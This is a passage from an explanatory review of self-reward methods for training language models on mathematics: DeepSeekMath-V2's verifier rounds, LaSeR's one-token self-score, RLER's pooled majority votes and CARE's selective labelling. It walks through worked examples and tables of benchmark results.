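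The method is weakest when it assigns a label of 1, because if every assessment misses a flaw, the proof counts as correct and the next verifier is trained to approve it. Meta-verification can't prevent this, since it examines only the faults that an assessment reports. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

To keep the verifier up to date with the generator, each round trains the verifier first and then a generator that starts from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. This training depends on the experts' original grades for proofs and reports, and the paper doesn't give their number.

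### A self-score in one token

Written assessments are expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, train a model to score its own solutions during ordinary RLVR, at the cost of computing one extra token. When a solution is finished, the method looks up the probability the model gives to a token $z$ that never occurs in normal text, such as one reserved for images. The score is

$$r_s=0.1\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y)+23\big),$$

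where −23 is roughly the token's log-probability before training. Training adds a penalty proportional to $(r_s-r_v)^2$, where $r_v$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model finishes the faulty shirt solution and gives the token a log-probability of −15. The score is 0.8, but the answer check gives 0, so the squared error is 0.64 and the update makes the token less probable. After a correct solution, the target is a log-probability of −13, or about two in a million, so the token still almost never appears in the text. In testing, a score above 0.5 means the model judges the solution correct.

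The self-score is also part of the reward. It contributes a tenth of each advantage, and the answer check contributes the rest. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with and without the self-score in the reward. The last two columns give F1, as on ProcessBench, but for the models' verdicts on their own complete solutions.

| Starting model | RLVR | LaSeR, self-score not in reward | LaSeR | RLVR, F1 | LaSeR, F1 |
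|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The large improvement is in self-checking. The RLVR models are a weak baseline because they weren't trained to give verdicts. For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B on 500,000 solutions. It scored 78.9 on the same task, so the probability of one token works almost as well as a second model.

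Using the self-score as a reward added only 0.1 to 1.6 points. This is unsurprising, since the self-score is trained to imitate an answer check that is already available. Yang and colleagues hope the self-score can also correct the check when a complicated answer format causes a mistake.

LaSeR needs a known answer for every training problem, but not when the finished model scores its solutions. The judge stays current with the policy because each update trains it on the policy's latest solutions. It scores whole responses and doesn't identify where an error is. Its score may also depend on length. Among solutions to one olympiad problem, the rank correlation between score and length was −0.83. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, so the lower scores may be partly justified, but a policy trained on the self-score alone might learn to write shorter solutions.

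The method also works less well outside mathematics. In the 2025 version of *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on general questions and used a small language model to check the answers. The self-score's F1 during training was only 65 to 70 percent. Adding the self-score to the reward lowered performance, so they left it out.

### Measuring the bias and pooling the votes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, try to improve the self-judge without any labels. They first measure what is wrong with it. Let $r_i$ be the reward a solution received, $r_i^*$ the reward it would get from the true answer, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward its own policy would have given it. The three measures are *noise*, *coupling* and *skew*:

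$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|,\qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}}-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

FN is the total by which rewards are too low, FP is the total by which they are too high, and $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct. The ratio FN/FP would equal $p/(1-p)$ if errors affected correct and incorrect solutions equally often. A negative skew means too much over-rewarding.

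A policy writes eight solutions to each of two problems. All eight are right on the first problem. On the second, the shirt problem, five give the wrong answer, 16.20, and three give the right one. A majority vote rewards the first group correctly and gets all eight rewards wrong in the second, so the noise is 0.5. The coupling is 1, because the policy's own vote is the reward. The vote under-rewards three solutions and over-rewards five, a ratio of 0.6. Since 11 of the 16 solutions are correct, errors equally likely on correct and incorrect solutions would give a ratio of 11/5, or 2.2, so the skew is −1.6. The skew is informative only over a batch, because on the shirt problem alone it is zero even though every reward is wrong.

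Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems and corrupted the true rewards in controlled ways to see which bias does the most harm. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-rewarding did more harm than under-rewarding. Strong coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

In another test, they used the true answers to correct some of the errors in majority-vote rewards.

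| Errors corrected | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6 |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6 |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1 |
| All over-rewards | 96.0 |
| All under-rewards | 74.8 |

The comparison between the last two rows is slightly unfair, because a wrong answer that wins the vote has at least as many solutions as the right one, so there are usually more over-rewards to correct. When the vote is wrong and all the over-rewards become 0, every solution to that problem has a reward of 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the problem drops out of training. The 96 percent therefore means that the model does very well if it learns only from problems on which its vote is right.

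Tan and colleagues can't know which those are without labels, so they use reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER) to try to improve the votes. They train two copies of the policy on different halves of the problems. Each copy writes eight solutions to a problem, and all 16 count in one vote. If the first copy's solutions split five to three for 16.20 and the second's split six to two for 32.40, the correct answer, then 32.40 wins nine to seven. The first copy's coupling falls from 1 to 0, because each of its solutions gets the opposite of the reward it would have received from that copy's vote alone.

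RLER also adjusts the reward to the strength of the vote. If $\bar p$ is the share of solutions that agree with a given one, averaged over the copies, and $\alpha$ is the ensemble's confidence in the winning answer, the reward is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,\bar p+\alpha\,[\text{answer won the vote}],$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0. The method drops some solutions with the winning answer when confidence is low, and merges the copies into a single model at the end.

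The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on DAPO, averaged over six sets of competition problems. Co-rewarding is another label-free method based on agreement.

| Reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight solutions right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Policy judges its own solutions | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
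| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues report a 6.2 percent gain over the best self-rewarding method and a result within 3.6 percent of RLVR. These percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

The gap to RLVR is much wider on the arithmetic problems, which the team generated to rule out contamination. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 41.5 percent to 71.5 percent with four copies and to 93.2 percent with true answers. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was right on 89.2 percent of the problems. That share fell to 75.8 percent with RLER and rose to 95.5 percent with true answers. Pooling the votes made the model more accurate on average, but it stopped finding correct solutions to some problems it had been able to solve.

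Most of the improvement came from the pooled vote. In the arithmetic ablation, pooling alone raised accuracy from 57.4 to 67.6 percent, and adding the other parts raised it to 71.5. But the copies start from the same weights, so they make many of the same errors. At the start of the DAPO run, the pooled vote was only 0.5 points more accurate than the copies' separate votes. The advantage grew to 4.9 points, then shrank to 2.1 by the end of training.

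The filter for doubtful votes is also weak, since it kept an average of 12.0 of 16 solutions when the winning answer was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. RLER's judges change along with the policy, but nothing outside the ensemble keeps them accurate.

### Buying labels for selected problems

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same collapse in majority-vote training. In the team's runs with three Qwen3 base models, the pseudo-labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped. Training stayed stable when the team gave zero weight to every problem with a wrong pseudo-label. This agrees with the 96 percent that Tan and colleagues reached by correcting over-rewards. Masking the wrong labels requires the true answers, so it identifies the cause of the collapse but isn't a practical remedy.

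To choose which problems to label with true answers, Wang and colleagues rank them by how much a label would change the update. If $A$ contains the advantages of the solutions under the true answer and $\tilde A$ contains those under the pseudo-label, the *corrective advantage gap* is the distance $\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$. Suppose five of eight solutions to the shirt problem end at 16.20, which wins the vote.

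| The other three solutions | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|
| All three correct | 5.66 |
| One correct, two with other errors | 4.88 |
| None correct | 2.83 |

When three solutions are correct, the advantages under the true answer are the reverse of those under the vote, and the gap between them is largest. When none are correct, all eight solutions would get a reward of 0 under the true label, so the label would only cancel a harmful update. Labels are therefore most valuable when the policy finds the right answer in some solutions but the vote picks a wrong one.

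The gap depends on the true answer, so the team's method, CARE, has to predict it before requesting a label. CARE uses two small classifiers, which take as input the model's internal states, the lengths of the solutions and the distribution of answers. One classifier estimates whether the vote is right. CARE keeps the votes most likely to be right by this estimate, on 10 or 25 percent of the problems depending on the model, and gives less weight to the less certain ones. For the rest, the other classifier predicts the gap, and CARE requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20 percent of the total. It leaves out the remaining problems, which make up more than half of the total.

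The experiments used DAPO. The team already had its answers, so it simulated the purchases. The figures are average accuracies on six sets of math problems.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
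| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Adding true labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the rest still harmed training. CARE even beat the method in the third row, which used the true answers to pick the problems with the largest gaps. That method still trained on every unlabelled problem, while CARE dropped votes that seemed unreliable. The other ways of choosing labels also gave better results when the team trained only on the labelled problems. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from ignoring bad pseudo-labels, in addition to obtaining good labels.

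CARE's classifiers keep learning from the labels it obtains, so they adapt as the policy changes. CARE uses about 3,500 labels for each pass through the data. With twice as many, the 1.7B model performed as well as it did when trained on all the labels. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics and logic puzzles.

### How much is still self-reward?

DeepSeekMath-V2, LaSeR and CARE all improve on a model's unaided judgement, but they use expert grades or known answers, so their gains can't all be credited to self-reward. This is clearest in LaSeR, whose policy learns almost entirely from the answer check. In CARE, removing the trusted votes lowered accuracy for all three Qwen3 models, so the model's own judgement added something to the outside labels. DeepSeekMath-V2 has no comparison run without expert grades, so the contribution of self-judgement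 there is unknown.

RLER's results strengthen the objection. It is the only one of these methods that uses no labels, and it fell more than 20 points short of true answers on clean arithmetic problems. In the same study, a policy that judged its own solutions fell to about half its original accuracy on the competition problems. He and colleagues had cited DeepSeekMath-V2 in support of training on self-verification, but its verifier was trained on expert grades, so its results are weak evidence of how well an untrained one would do.

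Expert grades can teach a model to find faults in proofs that no expert has seen, whereas an answer key helps only with the problems it covers. If that skill carries over to new proofs, a fixed set of expert grades can support a growing amount of training. DeepSeek's two rounds without human grading suggest that this works, at least for a while. However, the verifier may gradually stop catching a certain kind of error, and the automatic labels would then teach the next verifier to accept it too. To detect this, experts would have to grade a fresh sample of proofs after every automated round and count the flaws that all the checks had missed.
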